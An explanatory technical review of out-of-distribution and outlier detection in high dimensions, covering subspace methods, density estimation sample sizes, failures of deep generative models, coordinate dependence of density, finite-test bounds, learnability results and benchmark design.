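A network can also learn which of its features matter. *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ghosal, Sun and Li, 2024) introduces Subspace Nearest Neighbor (SNN), a method for classifiers with several classes. An ordinary classifier scores each class by multiplying every feature by a weight and adding up the products. During training, SNN adds up only the largest products, about 86 of 342 in the main experiment, and the selection can differ for each class and image. The network therefore learns to recognise a dog from a few relevant features, such as its nose and tail.

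SNN scores a new image by the distance from the image's features to those of the 20th-nearest training image. The method changes what the features represent, but at test time it uses all 342 of them and does not project them into a smaller space.

The table shows the results with CIFAR-100 photographs as normal data, averaged over several outlier datasets.

| Features used for each class in training | Outliers missed at 95% acceptance | AUROC |
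|---|---|---|
| All 342 | 47.2% | 85.3% |
| The most relevant quarter (SNN) | 31.3% | 90.8% |
| A random quarter | 42.2% | 85.0% |
| The least relevant quarter | 64.0% | 80.8% |

SNN clearly improves detection, but the lower dimension doesn't seem to be the main reason. Using a random quarter of the features reduces the dimension just as much, but gives about the same AUROC as using all of them.

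Ghosal and colleagues' supporting theorem also leaves most of the gain unexplained. It bounds the error of a density estimate based on the k-th nearest of N training points. The term that depends on the number of features, D, is proportional to (k/N)^(1/D). With k = 20 and N = 50,000, this term falls only from 0.98 for all 342 features to 0.91 for 86 (25% of them). Using about 17 features (5%) would reduce it to 0.63, but in the experiments detection was worse at 5% than at 25%. Ghosal and colleagues explain that too small a subspace loses information needed to separate normal data from outliers.

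SNN also improved detection of outliers that resemble the normal data, though by less. With CIFAR-10 as normal data and CIFAR-100 as outliers, the share of outliers missed fell from 58.3% to 50.1%.

### Embedding the whole dataset

Herrmann and colleagues look for the surface with multidimensional scaling, which places the observations in a space of few dimensions while changing the distances between them as little as possible. They then score the observations there with the local outlier factor. The method needs only a suitable distance between observations, so it also works for curves, shapes and graphs. They conclude that once a method has recovered the surface, detecting outliers is not necessarily harder in high-dimensional data than in low-dimensional data.

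Their embedding includes the outliers, which they assume make up at most about 10% of the data. An observation far from all the others can therefore take up a dimension of its own, whereas a projection fitted only to normal data might discard that direction. But this works only for a few directions at a time. Ten outliers that leave a flat surface in ten perpendicular directions need ten extra dimensions, and an embedding with fewer must place some of them closer to the normal data than they are.

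### Features from pretrained networks

Developers can also take features from a network that someone else has trained on a much larger dataset. Liznerski and colleagues did this in 2022 with CLIP, which had learned from 400 million images and their captions to give matching pairs similar features. To detect anything that isn't a ship, they compared each image with two captions, "a photo of a ship" and "a photo of something". If u is the list of features for the image, and v₁ and v₂ are those for the two captions, the score is

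score = 1 / (1 + exp(−100 · (u·v₂ − u·v₁)))

The detector used no training images of ships and no outliers, yet it set records on the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests with one normal class. It doesn't need outliers that cover the space because its score depends on a single number, the difference between two similarities. The captions determine the direction used to detect outliers, and CLIP's training made that direction meaningful.

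Liznerski and colleagues warn that the pretraining data may include kinds of objects that the test treats as unknown. They cite a check by CLIP's developers, in which removing overlapping data hardly lowered average performance. But the check doesn't show how well the detector would handle objects that rarely appear in captioned web images.

More recently, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of each prompt's representation at every layer of a language model. They trained a linear classifier on these estimates to separate malicious prompts from benign ones before the model answers. It was competitive with a similar classifier based on the model's uncertainty at each layer. The classifier only needs the estimates to differ between the two groups, so they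 can be useful even if, as Schulte and Rügamer argue, they don't measure the true dimension. Unlike measuring distance from the surface, though, this method needs examples of malicious prompts.

Pretrained features carry the same risk as any other projection. If the features encode that an image shows a screw but not whether its thread is damaged, no detector that uses only those features can find the damage.

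## Does modelling the density of normal data directly avoid the problem?

A density model trains on normal data alone. It doesn't need outliers surrounding the normal region, because it can assign low density to any place without training data. But it still needs enough normal data to estimate the density, and the developer still has to assume that outliers have low density. More data can fix a poor estimate, but it won't always make that assumption true.

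### How many normal points a density estimate needs

Kernel density estimation, the textbook method, places a small bump on each of n normal points X₁, …, Xₙ and averages the bumps:

p̂(x) = (1/n) · Σᵢ (1/h^d) · K(‖x − Xᵢ‖/h)

K is the shape of the bump, often a Gaussian curve, and the bandwidth h sets its width. Every bump is close to zero far from all the normal points, so a threshold on the estimate gives a region that is bounded in every direction, without using any outliers.

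Carnegie Mellon University's *Density Estimation*, a set of lecture notes, splits the error of this estimate into two parts. A wide bandwidth blurs the density, which adds a squared error proportional to h⁴ if the density has bounded second derivatives. A narrow bandwidth leaves few points within reach of x, which adds random error proportional to 1/(n·h^d). The best compromise is a bandwidth proportional to n^(−1/(4+d)), and the mean squared error then shrinks like

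n^(−4/(4+d))

No other estimator can guarantee a faster rate for every density this smooth. Cutting the error to a tenth takes about 18 times as much data in one dimension, 3,200 times as much in 10 dimensions, and 10^26 times as much in 100 dimensions.

Bernard Silverman's 1986 textbook on density estimation gives the sample sizes needed in one convenient case, where the data are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, the bumps are also Gaussian, and the bandwidth is the best one for estimating the density at the centre of the distribution. The table shows how many points are needed to bring the mean squared relative error at the centre below 0.1, or a typical error of about 30%.

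| Dimensions | Normal points needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 19 |
| 5 | 768 |
| 8 | 43,700 |
| 10 | 842,000 |

The same calculation gives about 2 × 10^13 points in 20 dimensions. The course notes *The curse of dimensionality* use only the rate, ignoring constants, and find that matching the error bound for 100 points in one dimension takes about 63,000 points in eight. Such figures depend on how error is measured. Scott and Wand (1991), in *Feasibility of Multivariate Density Estimates*, found that absolute error requires substantially smaller samples than squared error.

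The notes from Carnegie Mellon University call precise density estimation "hopeless" in high dimensions and suggest the more modest goal of estimating a smoothed version of the density. If we keep the bandwidth h fixed, the error in estimating this smoothed density shrinks like √(log n / n) in any dimension d. The constant factor still depends on h^d, so the choice of bandwidth matters a great deal.

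In the 100-dimensional Gaussian example, each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1. With a bandwidth of 1, it takes about 3 × 10^13 normal points to reduce the standard error at a typical point to the size of the smoothed density. With a bandwidth of 2, it takes about 200. The wider bandwidth blurs the distribution to more than twice its true width, but the smoothed density still falls steadily with distance from the centre. A few thousand normal points would therefore be enough to detect the fault that doubles every coordinate.

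Blurring does more damage when the normal data have fine structure. In Sipple's thermostat example, the room temperature and the setting both vary over many degrees but normally stay close to each other. A bandwidth of several degrees would hide a gap of several degrees between them. In the extreme case, the data lie exactly on a lower-dimensional surface and have no ordinary density, because the ratio of probability to volume grows without limit as we zoom in on the surface. Only the smoothed density is then well defined.

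The same notes describe a threshold that keeps the false alarm rate at or below a chosen level for any distribution and any sample size, even when the density estimate is poor. The threshold is based on how a new input's estimated density ranks among those of the normal points. With a poor estimate, the detector instead misses more outliers.

### Distances in high dimensions

When the bandwidth is narrow and the points are far apart, the nearest normal point contributes almost all of the kernel estimate. The estimate then ranks inputs much like a nearest-neighbour score, which is the distance to the nearest normal point or to the k-th nearest.

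Such scores seem to face a problem of their own, because distances in high dimensions become nearly equal. Take two random points x and y with independent coordinates. Their squared distance is the sum of d terms (xᵢ − yᵢ)². If each term has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the sum has mean d·μ and standard deviation σ·√d, so its relative spread is

σ·√d / (d·μ) = (σ/μ) / √d

Taking the square root to get the distance roughly halves the relative spread. For Gaussian coordinates, the relative spread of the distance is about 0.71/√d, which is 7% in 100 dimensions and 0.7% in 10,000. More data would not change these percentages.

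Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012), in *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, cite a 1999 theorem by Beyer and colleagues that if the relative spread of the points' lengths shrinks to zero, the gap between the farthest and the nearest point becomes negligible compared with the distance to the nearest. But they argue that this concentration is not the main problem, because extra dimensions can also carry extra information about an outlier. When they placed one outlier two standard deviations from the mean in every coordinate among 100,000 Gaussian points, it stood out more clearly as the number of dimensions grew.

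For example, a detector could score each input by its average squared distance from the normal data. In the Gaussian example, this score equals r² + d, where r is the input's distance from the centre. Suppose an outlier has the value 2 in some coordinates and ordinary random values in the others.

| Dimensions | Coordinates with the value 2 | Typical score of normal data | Average score of outlier | Gap in standard deviations |
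|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 20 ± 4.5 | 50 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 200 ± 14 | 500 | 21 |
| 100 | 10 | 200 ± 14 | 230 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 200 ± 14 | 203 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2,000 ± 45 | 2,030 | 0.7 |

When every coordinate carries information, the gap grows like √d. Irrelevant coordinates add spread without adding to the gap, so they make the outlier harder to detect. Zimek and colleagues found the same pattern when they kept the dimension at 100 and varied the number of relevant coordinates. Different outliers can also differ from normal data in different coordinates, so no single selection of features works for all of them.

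A detector that uses only the exact density can also miss an outlier that differs from normal data in just a few coordinates, because the log-density sums contributions from all coordinates, much as the distance from a surface does. Unlimited normal data would not fix this.

Zimek and colleagues add that ranking points by distance can work well even when the distances are hard to interpret. Thresholds are harder to set. In 100 dimensions, increasing a ball's radius by 5% multiplies its volume by about 130, so a density estimated by counting neighbours depends heavily on the radius.

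### Outliers with a higher density than normal data

Neural density models can learn structure in images that a kernel estimate can't. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether such a model gives low density to images of an unfamiliar kind. They mainly used Glow, a normalising flow. This type of network converts an image x into an equally long list of numbers z that should look like Gaussian noise, and it can reverse the conversion exactly. Its log density is

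log p(x) = log p_noise(z) + log |det ∂z/∂x|

The second part, the volume term, measures how much the network stretches the space around x.

The table gives the results in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of pixel values. A lower figure means a higher density.

| Training images | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.464 |
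| CIFAR-10 photographs | SVHN house numbers | 2.389 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | Fashion-MNIST clothing | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | MNIST digits | 1.833 |

The model gave house numbers a higher density than photographs like those it had trained on. The gap of 1.075 bits per pixel value adds up to about 3,300 bits over 3,072 values. Two other kinds of model, a PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, produced the same ordering, as did Glow models trained on faces or on ImageNet. A Glow model trained on house numbers, however, gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower density than house numbers.

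Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, repeated the test with a more recent type of flow. With CIFAR-10 photographs as normal data and house numbers as outliers, the density had an AUROC of 10.5%, which means it was usually higher for a house number than for a photograph. With the roles swapped, the AUROC was 98.0%.

Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected that the volume term caused the problem, since it was much higher for house numbers while the noise term was slightly lower. But a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image had the same problem. Stopping training early would not have prevented it, because the model assigned higher density to house numbers throughout training.

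The CIFAR-10 model would almost never generate a house number, even though it assigns them a high density. A Glow model trained on house numbers encodes them in 2.057 bits per dimension, 0.332 fewer than the CIFAR-10 model uses. That difference adds up to about 1,020 bits per image. By a standard estimate from information theory, the CIFAR-10 model's probability of generating a typical house number is therefore at most about 2^(−1,020), or 10^(−307). The total probability is this small because house numbers fill such a tiny volume.

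### Where the data are and where the density is highest

A region of high density can contain almost no samples, even when the modelled density is exactly right. In a standard 100-dimensional Gaussian, the log density at distance r from the centre is a constant minus r²/2. A typical sample has r² close to 100, so the log density is about 50 nats higher at the centre than at a typical sample, and the density is about 5 × 10^21 times as high. Yet only about one sample in 10^15 falls within half the typical distance of the centre, because the volume there is so small. Almost all samples lie in a thin shell with a radius of about 10.

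This shell is the typical set, the set of points whose log density is close to the average for the distribution. In the example, the log density of normal points has a standard deviation of about 7 nats, and the log density at the centre is about seven standard deviations above the average.

Suppose the outliers are Gaussian with the same centre as the normal data but half the spread in every coordinate. Their squared radius is about 25, so their log density is about 37 nats higher than that of typical normal data. A detector using the exact density would rank nearly all of them as more normal than the normal data. Images of house numbers may be a similar case. For flows with a constant volume term, Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the difference in density to the means and variances of the two datasets and the model's curvature.

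None of this contradicts the equivalence between density thresholds and classifiers trained on uniform outliers. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that ranking inputs by density gives the best possible AUROC when outliers are uniform. Uniform outliers practically never land near the centre of a 100-dimensional Gaussian, so accepting the centre as normal lets almost none of them through. The guarantee doesn't cover house numbers because they are not uniform outliers.

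A typicality test flags an input if its log density is either too low or too high. It would flag the centre and the narrow cluster of outliers, but it still relies on log density alone. A point with the value 10 in one coordinate and 0 in the other 99 has a squared radius of 100, so it passes the test, although such a point would almost never occur in normal data.

### Density depends on the coordinates

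Le Lan and Dinh show in *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* that the meaning of a density is uncertain even in one dimension. Density is probability per unit of volume, and a change of coordinates changes the volumes. If f is a smooth, invertible change of coordinates and z = f(x), then

density at z = (density at x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

The density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where f squeezes them together. For example, suppose the natural logarithm of a network session's size in kilobytes follows a standard bell curve. A developer could record either the size or its logarithm.

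| Session size | Density per kilobyte | Density per unit of log size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 KB | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| 1 KB | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5 KB | 0.02 | 0.11 |

When size is measured in kilobytes, the 0.2 KB session has the highest density of the three, 25 times that of the 5 KB session. On the logarithmic scale, these two have equal density and the 1 KB session has the highest. Changing the scale doesn't change the sessions or their probabilities, so no amount of data can determine which ranking is right.

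The developer could also replace each size with its percentile. Every percentile from 0 to 100 is equally common, so the density is constant. Neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can then distinguish any session from the rest. Le Lan and Dinh extend this result to any number of dimensions, for data with positive density throughout a convex region. They also prove that a suitable change of coordinates can give every point almost any density we choose.

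Fixing the overall distribution doesn't remove the ambiguity. "Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection" shows how to exchange the densities of any two points in two or more dimensions while leaving the distribution unchanged. The method makes the data uniform, rotates a small ball so that the two points trade places, and then maps the data back to its original distribution. So even if a representation makes the data exactly Gaussian, its density does not determine which inputs are outliers.

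These changes of coordinates are artificial, and Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that developers rarely tamper with their features in this way. But ordinary pixel values are also the result of arbitrary choices, such as how a manufacturer tunes a camera's sensor. In one of their examples, nearly all the pixels in an image are shades of black and about one in a thousand is white. The black pixels spread over a thousand times as much colour space as the white ones, so both have the same density. A density threshold then flags neither, but it does flag one rare shade of dark grey that looks much like black. (The paper prints the share of white pixels as 1001⁻³, but the densities match only if it is 1/1001.)

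*Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives another example, in which searching for low-density points fails after a change of coordinates because the normal data then line up closely with the anomalies.

Dividing the density of normal data by the density of a background distribution avoids this problem, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor and the ratio stays the same. But the developer has to choose the background, which amounts to guessing how outliers are distributed. A threshold on the density alone corresponds to a background that is uniform in whatever coordinates the developer used.

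### Is the model wrong?

Researchers disagree about whether a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would still assign too high a density to images of house numbers. In the review by Bomatter and colleagues, one group of explanations is based on the typical set. A second, from Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, attributes the problem to errors in the learned density. A third holds that low-level features, such as smooth areas of colour, affect the density much more than the content of the image does.

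The second explanation depends on whether the true density of house numbers among CIFAR-10 photographs is exactly zero or just low. A density of zero stays zero in any coordinates. If the true density is zero, the high density that models assign to house numbers is an error, which unlimited data and a flexible enough model would correct. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that it is zero, because adding even slight Gaussian noise to the photographs makes the density positive everywhere. The ranking of images by density then depends on the coordinates again, even for a perfect model.

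Bomatter and colleagues found direct support for the third explanation. The images with the highest density were simple ones with constant backgrounds, including some CIFAR-10 photographs. Neighbouring pixels in a smooth image are easy to predict from one another, so a model can give the image a high density without recognising what it shows. This bias can exist alongside either of the other two explanations.

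### Repairs

Many fixes replace the density with a ratio. The score becomes log p_normal(x) − log p_background(x), where p_background comes from a second model, and the subtraction removes whatever the two models have in common. A suitable background model is hard to find. One shortcut replaces it with the size of the image as a compressed PNG file, since a compressor also gives short codes to simple images. Another, called likelihood regret, adjusts the model to the test image and measures how much the density it assigns to that image rises, which takes extra computation for every input.

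Other methods add measurements to the density. WAIC trains several models and penalises inputs on which they disagree. DoSE (density of states estimation) checks whether the density, the noise term and the volume term are all typical of normal data. In 2024, Kamkari and colleagues combined the density with the local intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many directions the model's data vary in near the input. A high density with a low local dimension suggests a region too thin to hold much probability. Their calculation is practical for constrained flows such as Glow, but Bomatter and colleagues consider that it requires too much computation for modern flows.

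Bomatter and colleagues instead test the noise that a flow produces from an image:

1. They convert the image into a list of 3,072 numbers. If it came from the normal data and the flow were perfect, these numbers would be independent draws from a standard bell curve.
2. They compare the distribution of the numbers with the bell curve, using a standard measure called the Anderson–Darling statistic.
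3. They check the list for repeating patterns, which independent numbers would not show.
4. They rank both results against those for held-out normal images and use the more unusual of the two ranks as the score.

This test would catch the point with the value 10 in one coordinate and 0 in the other 99, because those values look nothing like draws from a bell curve. The table compares AUROCs for different pairs of normal data and outliers. CelebA is a collection of celebrity face photographs.

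| Score | CIFAR-10, outliers SVHN | CIFAR-10, outliers CelebA | CelebA, outliers CIFAR-10 | CelebA, outliers SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density alone | 10.5% | 49.6% | 72.8% | 17.9% |
| WAIC | 33.2% | 45.0% | 60.9% | 44.9% |
| PNG correction | 78.2% | 61.5% | 22.4% | 7.7% |
| Typicality test | 79.0% | 42.1% | 68.8% | 65.6% |
| DoSE | 80.2% | 43.2% | 71.7% | 77.6% |
| Noise test | 94.6% | 67.1% | 91.0% | 98.6% |

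The older fixes improve on the best-known failure but don't work reliably in other cases. The PNG correction does far worse on faces than the density alone. The noise test is best in all four columns, but it still misranks a third of the pairs when faces are the outliers for CIFAR-10.

The test's success is also an empirical finding, not a guarantee. By Le Lan and Dinh's argument, a flow could turn normal data into ordinary Gaussian noise and still turn some outlier into ordinary-looking noise. The test also made the opposite error, flagging some CIFAR-10 photographs because the flows in these experiments failed to turn large areas of constant background into proper noise.

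Diffusion models offer further scores, such as DiffPath, which measures how fast and how sharply the path from an image to noise changes. DiffPath separated CIFAR-10 from CelebA with an AUROC of 99.9% in a test that enlarged the smaller CIFAR-10 images, which made them blurry. The AUROC fell to 50.2% when its developers shrank the CelebA images instead, so the score had been detecting the blur.

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticises likelihood ratios, typicality tests and similar fixes for reducing a whole model to one or a few numbers. Its method keeps the responses of the model's individual parts, but it evaluates batches of inputs rather than single inputs.

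### Density of features instead of pixels

Järve and colleagues asked whether the failures are specific to pixels. They trained a diffusion model to estimate the density of features from ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. The table compares this model with simpler scores on the same features. Each cell gives the AUROC for outliers similar to the normal data, then the AUROC for very different ones.

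| Score | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-200 (200 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Density from diffusion model | 87.3% / 91.7% | 52.2% / 63.8% |
| Single Gaussian, features treated as independent | 69.2% / 75.4% | 70.9% / 77.2% |
| Kernel density estimate | 59.6% / 60.8% | 50.7% / 50.8% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 90.6% / 93.0% | 81.6% / 93.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model's density came close to the best methods. It also detected house numbers well, with an AUROC of 93.3%. This supports the view that pixels are poor coordinates for density-based detection, although the classifier that produced the features had also learned from class labels.

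The ImageNet-200 results look more like a failure to estimate the density well. Nearest-neighbour distance worked well on the same features, so the features contain the information needed to separate the outliers. A single Gaussian also outperformed the far more flexible diffusion model. Järve and colleagues suspect that their network was too small, or trained too briefly, to learn the density of 200 classes. The kernel estimate performed at chance, which might be expected with 512 features, but a badly chosen bandwidth could have the same effect.

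## What can a test on a finite set of outliers show?

All the detectors compared so far were scored on particular sets of outliers. Test outliers can't cover a high-dimensional space any more than training outliers can. A test can still measure a detector's miss rate precisely, but only for outliers from the same source as those in the test set.

### What 300 caught outliers prove

Suppose a detector catches all of 300 test outliers, drawn independently from one source. If the detector misses a share p of the outliers from that source, the chance of such a clean result is

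(1 − p)^300

A detector that misses 1% of outliers has a 4.9% chance of catching all 300 in a random test sample. If a detector catches all 300, the developer can therefore be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 1%. In general, catching all n outliers limits the miss rate to about 3/n at the same confidence level, so showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million outliers with no misses.

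The dimension of the data doesn't appear in this formula. The test estimates only the average miss rate for that source, not where in the space the misses lie.

The bound holds only if the outliers are independent. If 300 network records come from three attacks, with 100 nearly identical records each, they count as roughly three independent outliers. Catching all three attacks only rules out miss rates above 63% for new attacks.

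Choosing a detector by its test result also weakens the bound. If a developer tries 40 detectors on the same 300 outliers and keeps one that catches them all, the bound has to hold for all 40, so it rises to about 2.2%. Lee and colleagues reported the best test result for each method, which makes their scores somewhat optimistic.

A change in the source of outliers matters more. Suppose nine in ten future outliers come from the tested source and the rest come from a source that the detector always misses. The overall miss rate can then be almost 11%, even though the detector caught every test outlier. Testing more outliers from the first source can't reveal this problem. The gap between test results and performance on real outliers can be large when the test outliers are synthetic. Zhou and colleagues' classifiers separated synthetic outliers perfectly from normal data, yet their network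 accepted many real attacks.

False alarms are easier to limit than misses because the developer can sample normal data. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) notes that the ranking method that limits false alarms for density estimates also works for other detection scores. For example, a detector could compare each new input with 999 held-out normal inputs and flag it only if at most 49 of them look at least as unusual. Its false alarm rate would then be at most 5%. Misses have no equivalent bound because nobody can hold out a random sample of all future outliers.

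### Success on one dataset, failure on the next

Before building their generator, Lee and colleagues trained classifiers with the same confidence penalty, using real images as outliers. The table shows the share of test outliers the detector caught when it accepted 95% of normal images.

| Normal data | Training outliers | Test outliers | Caught without training outliers | Caught with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
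| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers (SVHN) | House numbers | 13.7% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | TinyImageNet photographs | 13.6% | 9.9% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | LSUN scenes | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | Gaussian noise | 2.8% | 3.3% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-10 photographs | 47.4% | 99.9% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 photographs | TinyImageNet photographs | 49.0% | 100.0% |
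| House numbers | CIFAR-10 photographs | LSUN scenes | 46.3% | 100.0% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 photographs | Gaussian noise | 56.1% | 100.0% |

If the developer had tested the CIFAR-10 detector only on the house numbers in SVHN, it would have looked almost perfect. The SVHN test set has 26,032 images, enough to measure the detector's miss rate on house numbers to within about 0.05 percentage points. But it missed nine in ten TinyImageNet photographs, slightly more than before it was trained on any outliers.

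Lee and colleagues suspect that house numbers do not effectively cover the other test outliers. The penalty lowers confidence only where house numbers occur, and a photograph of an unfamiliar object looks nothing like a house number. The network can therefore keep the penalty low just by learning to recognise house numbers. When the roles are swapped, house numbers become the normal data. They are much more uniform, and the network can reject almost anything else.

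The drop from 13.6% to 9.9% is small, and the detector was already weak. The experiment is therefore evidence that training on one kind of outlier may not help with another. It is weaker evidence that such training does serious harm.

Training with an explicit outlier class has the same limitation. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a network trained with keyboards and porcupines as its normal classes and cups and skyscrapers as its outlier examples. The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble the cups, but did not reliably reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to the normal classes. A test on only bottles and cans would not have shown this failure.

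### Why no method works for every kind of outlier

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask whether a better method could handle every source of outliers after training only on normal data. They consider a set of cases, each with its own distributions of normal data and outliers. They call detection learnable for the set if one method approaches the lowest possible error in every case as the number of normal examples grows.

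Detection is provably not learnable if it must work in every possible case. The problem arises when normal data and outliers overlap. In an extreme example, both have exactly the same distribution. The best detector then accepts everything if 10% of inputs are outliers and rejects everything if 90% are, with an error rate of 10% in both cases.

The training data are the same in both situations, so the method can't adapt its detector to either one. Whatever share of inputs the detector accepts, its two error rates add up to 100%. At least one of them is therefore 50% or more, which is at least 40 points above the best possible rate. More normal data would not change this.

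Requiring that normal data and outliers never overlap isn't enough either. Fang and colleagues proved this for classifiers of limited complexity, and Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved it without that restriction. Their argument needs only one dimension:

1. In the first case, the normal data spread evenly over the line from 0 to 1.
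2. In the other cases, the normal data avoid one tiny gap on the line, and every outlier sits at a single point inside the gap.
3. If the gap is small enough, the training data will almost never reveal that it exists.
4. The gap could be anywhere. A detector that is safe in all these cases has to reject nearly every point on the line, which means rejecting most of the normal data in the first case.

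If a share α of inputs are outliers, then for every method there is some case where its average error is at least α(1 − α). For α = 10%, this minimum is 9%, close to the 10% error of a detector that accepts everything. The argument also disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. They had proposed that detection is learnable whenever a class of classifiers is simple enough for ordinary learning and contains a classifier that handles both normal data and outliers well.

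Garov and Chaudhuri then worked out which further assumptions make detection learnable. They also asked whether a single sample size could be enough for all distributions, since a method may need more data for some than for others.

| Assumption | Learnable with enough normal data? | Is one sample size enough for all cases? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal data and outliers do not overlap | No | No |
| They are more than a known distance apart | Yes | Only if the normal region has a known maximum width |
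| No overlap, and one of the two densities is smooth to a known degree | Yes | Only if the normal region has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and the normal region is convex | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| The same, and the normal data have a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions, even with a known maximum width |

If outliers stay more than a distance τ from the normal data, the detector can accept everything within τ of a training example. It then accepts no outliers, so its only errors are false alarms. To limit these, the proof divides a region around the normal data into fewer than (2√d · R/τ)^d cells, where R is the maximum width, and requires enough normal examples to put at least one in every cell that holds a significant share of the data.

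For R = 10τ, the formula gives about 10^22 cells in 12 dimensions and 10^278 in 119 dimensions, so the covering problem also applies to normal data. These counts are a worst case, and data near a low-dimensional surface would occupy far fewer cells. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors succeed in practice partly because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties of this kind.

Fang and colleagues proved that, when normal data and outliers do not overlap, a large enough neural network can learn to detect outliers only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a small colour image with 256 levels per colour channel can take about 10^7,398 forms. We can therefore infer little about any real training set from a guarantee that holds in the limit of unlimited data.

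They conclude that developers should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere. Their positive results include the case where outliers stay a fixed distance from the normal data. They leave open when outliers close to the normal data can be detected, because these may overlap with it.

### How benchmarks choose their outliers

Benchmarks for image classifiers now use several outlier datasets and group them by difficulty. *OpenOOD* (2022) defined near outliers as images of new classes in a similar style, and far outliers as images that also differ visibly in style. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the near group contains photographs of other objects, and the far group contains digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

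*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a revised benchmark, uses separate classes of outliers for training, choosing settings and testing. In the first version, some training and test classes overlapped, so detectors could learn about the test outliers in advance. The revision also removes 1,203 TinyImageNet photographs that overlapped with the normal data, and leaves out older test sets whose images had obvious processing artefacts, because a detector could succeed by recognising the artefacts.

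They tested 40 methods. The table gives AUROCs for four of them, first for near outliers and then for far ones. ASH simplifies a trained network's features before computing a score.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 200 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 88.0% / 90.7% | 83.3% / 90.1% | 76.0% / 85.2% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 90.6% / 93.0% | 81.6% / 93.2% | 71.1% / 90.2% |
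| ASH | 75.3% / 78.5% | 82.4% / 93.9% | 78.2% / 95.7% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8% / 96.0% | 84.8% / 89.0% | – |

No method was best in every test. ASH beat the others on 1,000 ImageNet classes but was the worst of the four on CIFAR-10. With 200 ImageNet classes, outlier exposure detected near outliers better than the plain class probability did, but far outliers slightly worse. The training outliers were photographs from the other 800 ImageNet classes, which probably resemble the near outliers more than the far ones.

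Rankings remain unstable for newer detectors built on models that match images with text. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) compared such detectors in 13 settings and found that the best one changed in seven of them. After controls for differences between benchmarks, it still changed in five. NegLabel, a detector that compares images with words from a large dictionary, worked well when the dictionary covered the kinds of outlier that appeared, but failed on images like those in CIFAR.

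The near and far groups describe difficulty only roughly. The 1,000 ImageNet classes are so diverse that Zhang and colleagues could not decide by content which outliers were near, so they grouped the datasets by how well existing detectors performed on them. A new kind of detector might perform poorly on different datasets.

Researchers also keep using the same few datasets. *RankOOD* (2025), for instance, compares its method with 34 others on OpenOOD's near and far groups. Even if each developer tunes on separate validation outliers instead of the test set, the field can still gradually favour methods that suit these datasets.

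### What the scores measure

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that better test sets won't fix detectors built on ordinary classifiers. These detectors measure whether the classifier is unsure of the label or whether an input's features are unusual, neither of which is the same as whether the input comes from a different distribution.

A classifier can be unsure about normal data when more than one label fits, as in the many ImageNet photographs that show several objects. When the paper compared only these photographs with outliers, the AUROC was about 60%. Classifiers can also be confident about outliers. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, detectors based on class scores missed more than 60% of outliers on average when they accepted 95% of normal images.

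Features fail when training did not require the classifier to learn the relevant difference. A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and lorries gave dogs almost the same features as cats, and a detector using those features had an AUROC of 53.7% for dogs. The paper also reports results for a linear classifier trained on the features of both normal images and test outliers, an advantage no real detector has, to find out how much of this error is unavoidable. Even with features from the largest network tested, this classifier's AUROC was below 95% on a hard set of outliers.

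Much of the remaining error came from irrelevant features. Keeping only the directions most useful for a given outlier dataset raised the AUROC by more than ten points on average. But directions chosen for one dataset made detection worse on others, so a developer can't choose the directions without knowing which outliers will appear.

A high AUROC is also weak evidence that a detector can tell one kind of outlier from another. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested several detectors on CIFAR-10 and found high AUROCs for many kinds of outlier, but the scores for different kinds overlapped so much that they were a poor guide to which kind an input belonged to. A detector may therefore give similar scores to a mirrored photograph and a handwritten digit.

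The paper's criticism is strongest for detectors that are trained without outliers and use a classifier's features or class scores. Many of these detectors perform well on far outliers, and the paper doesn't show that detection always fails. It explains that success on one dataset predicts so little about performance on another because each dataset may differ from the normal data in features that the classifier learned or ignored.

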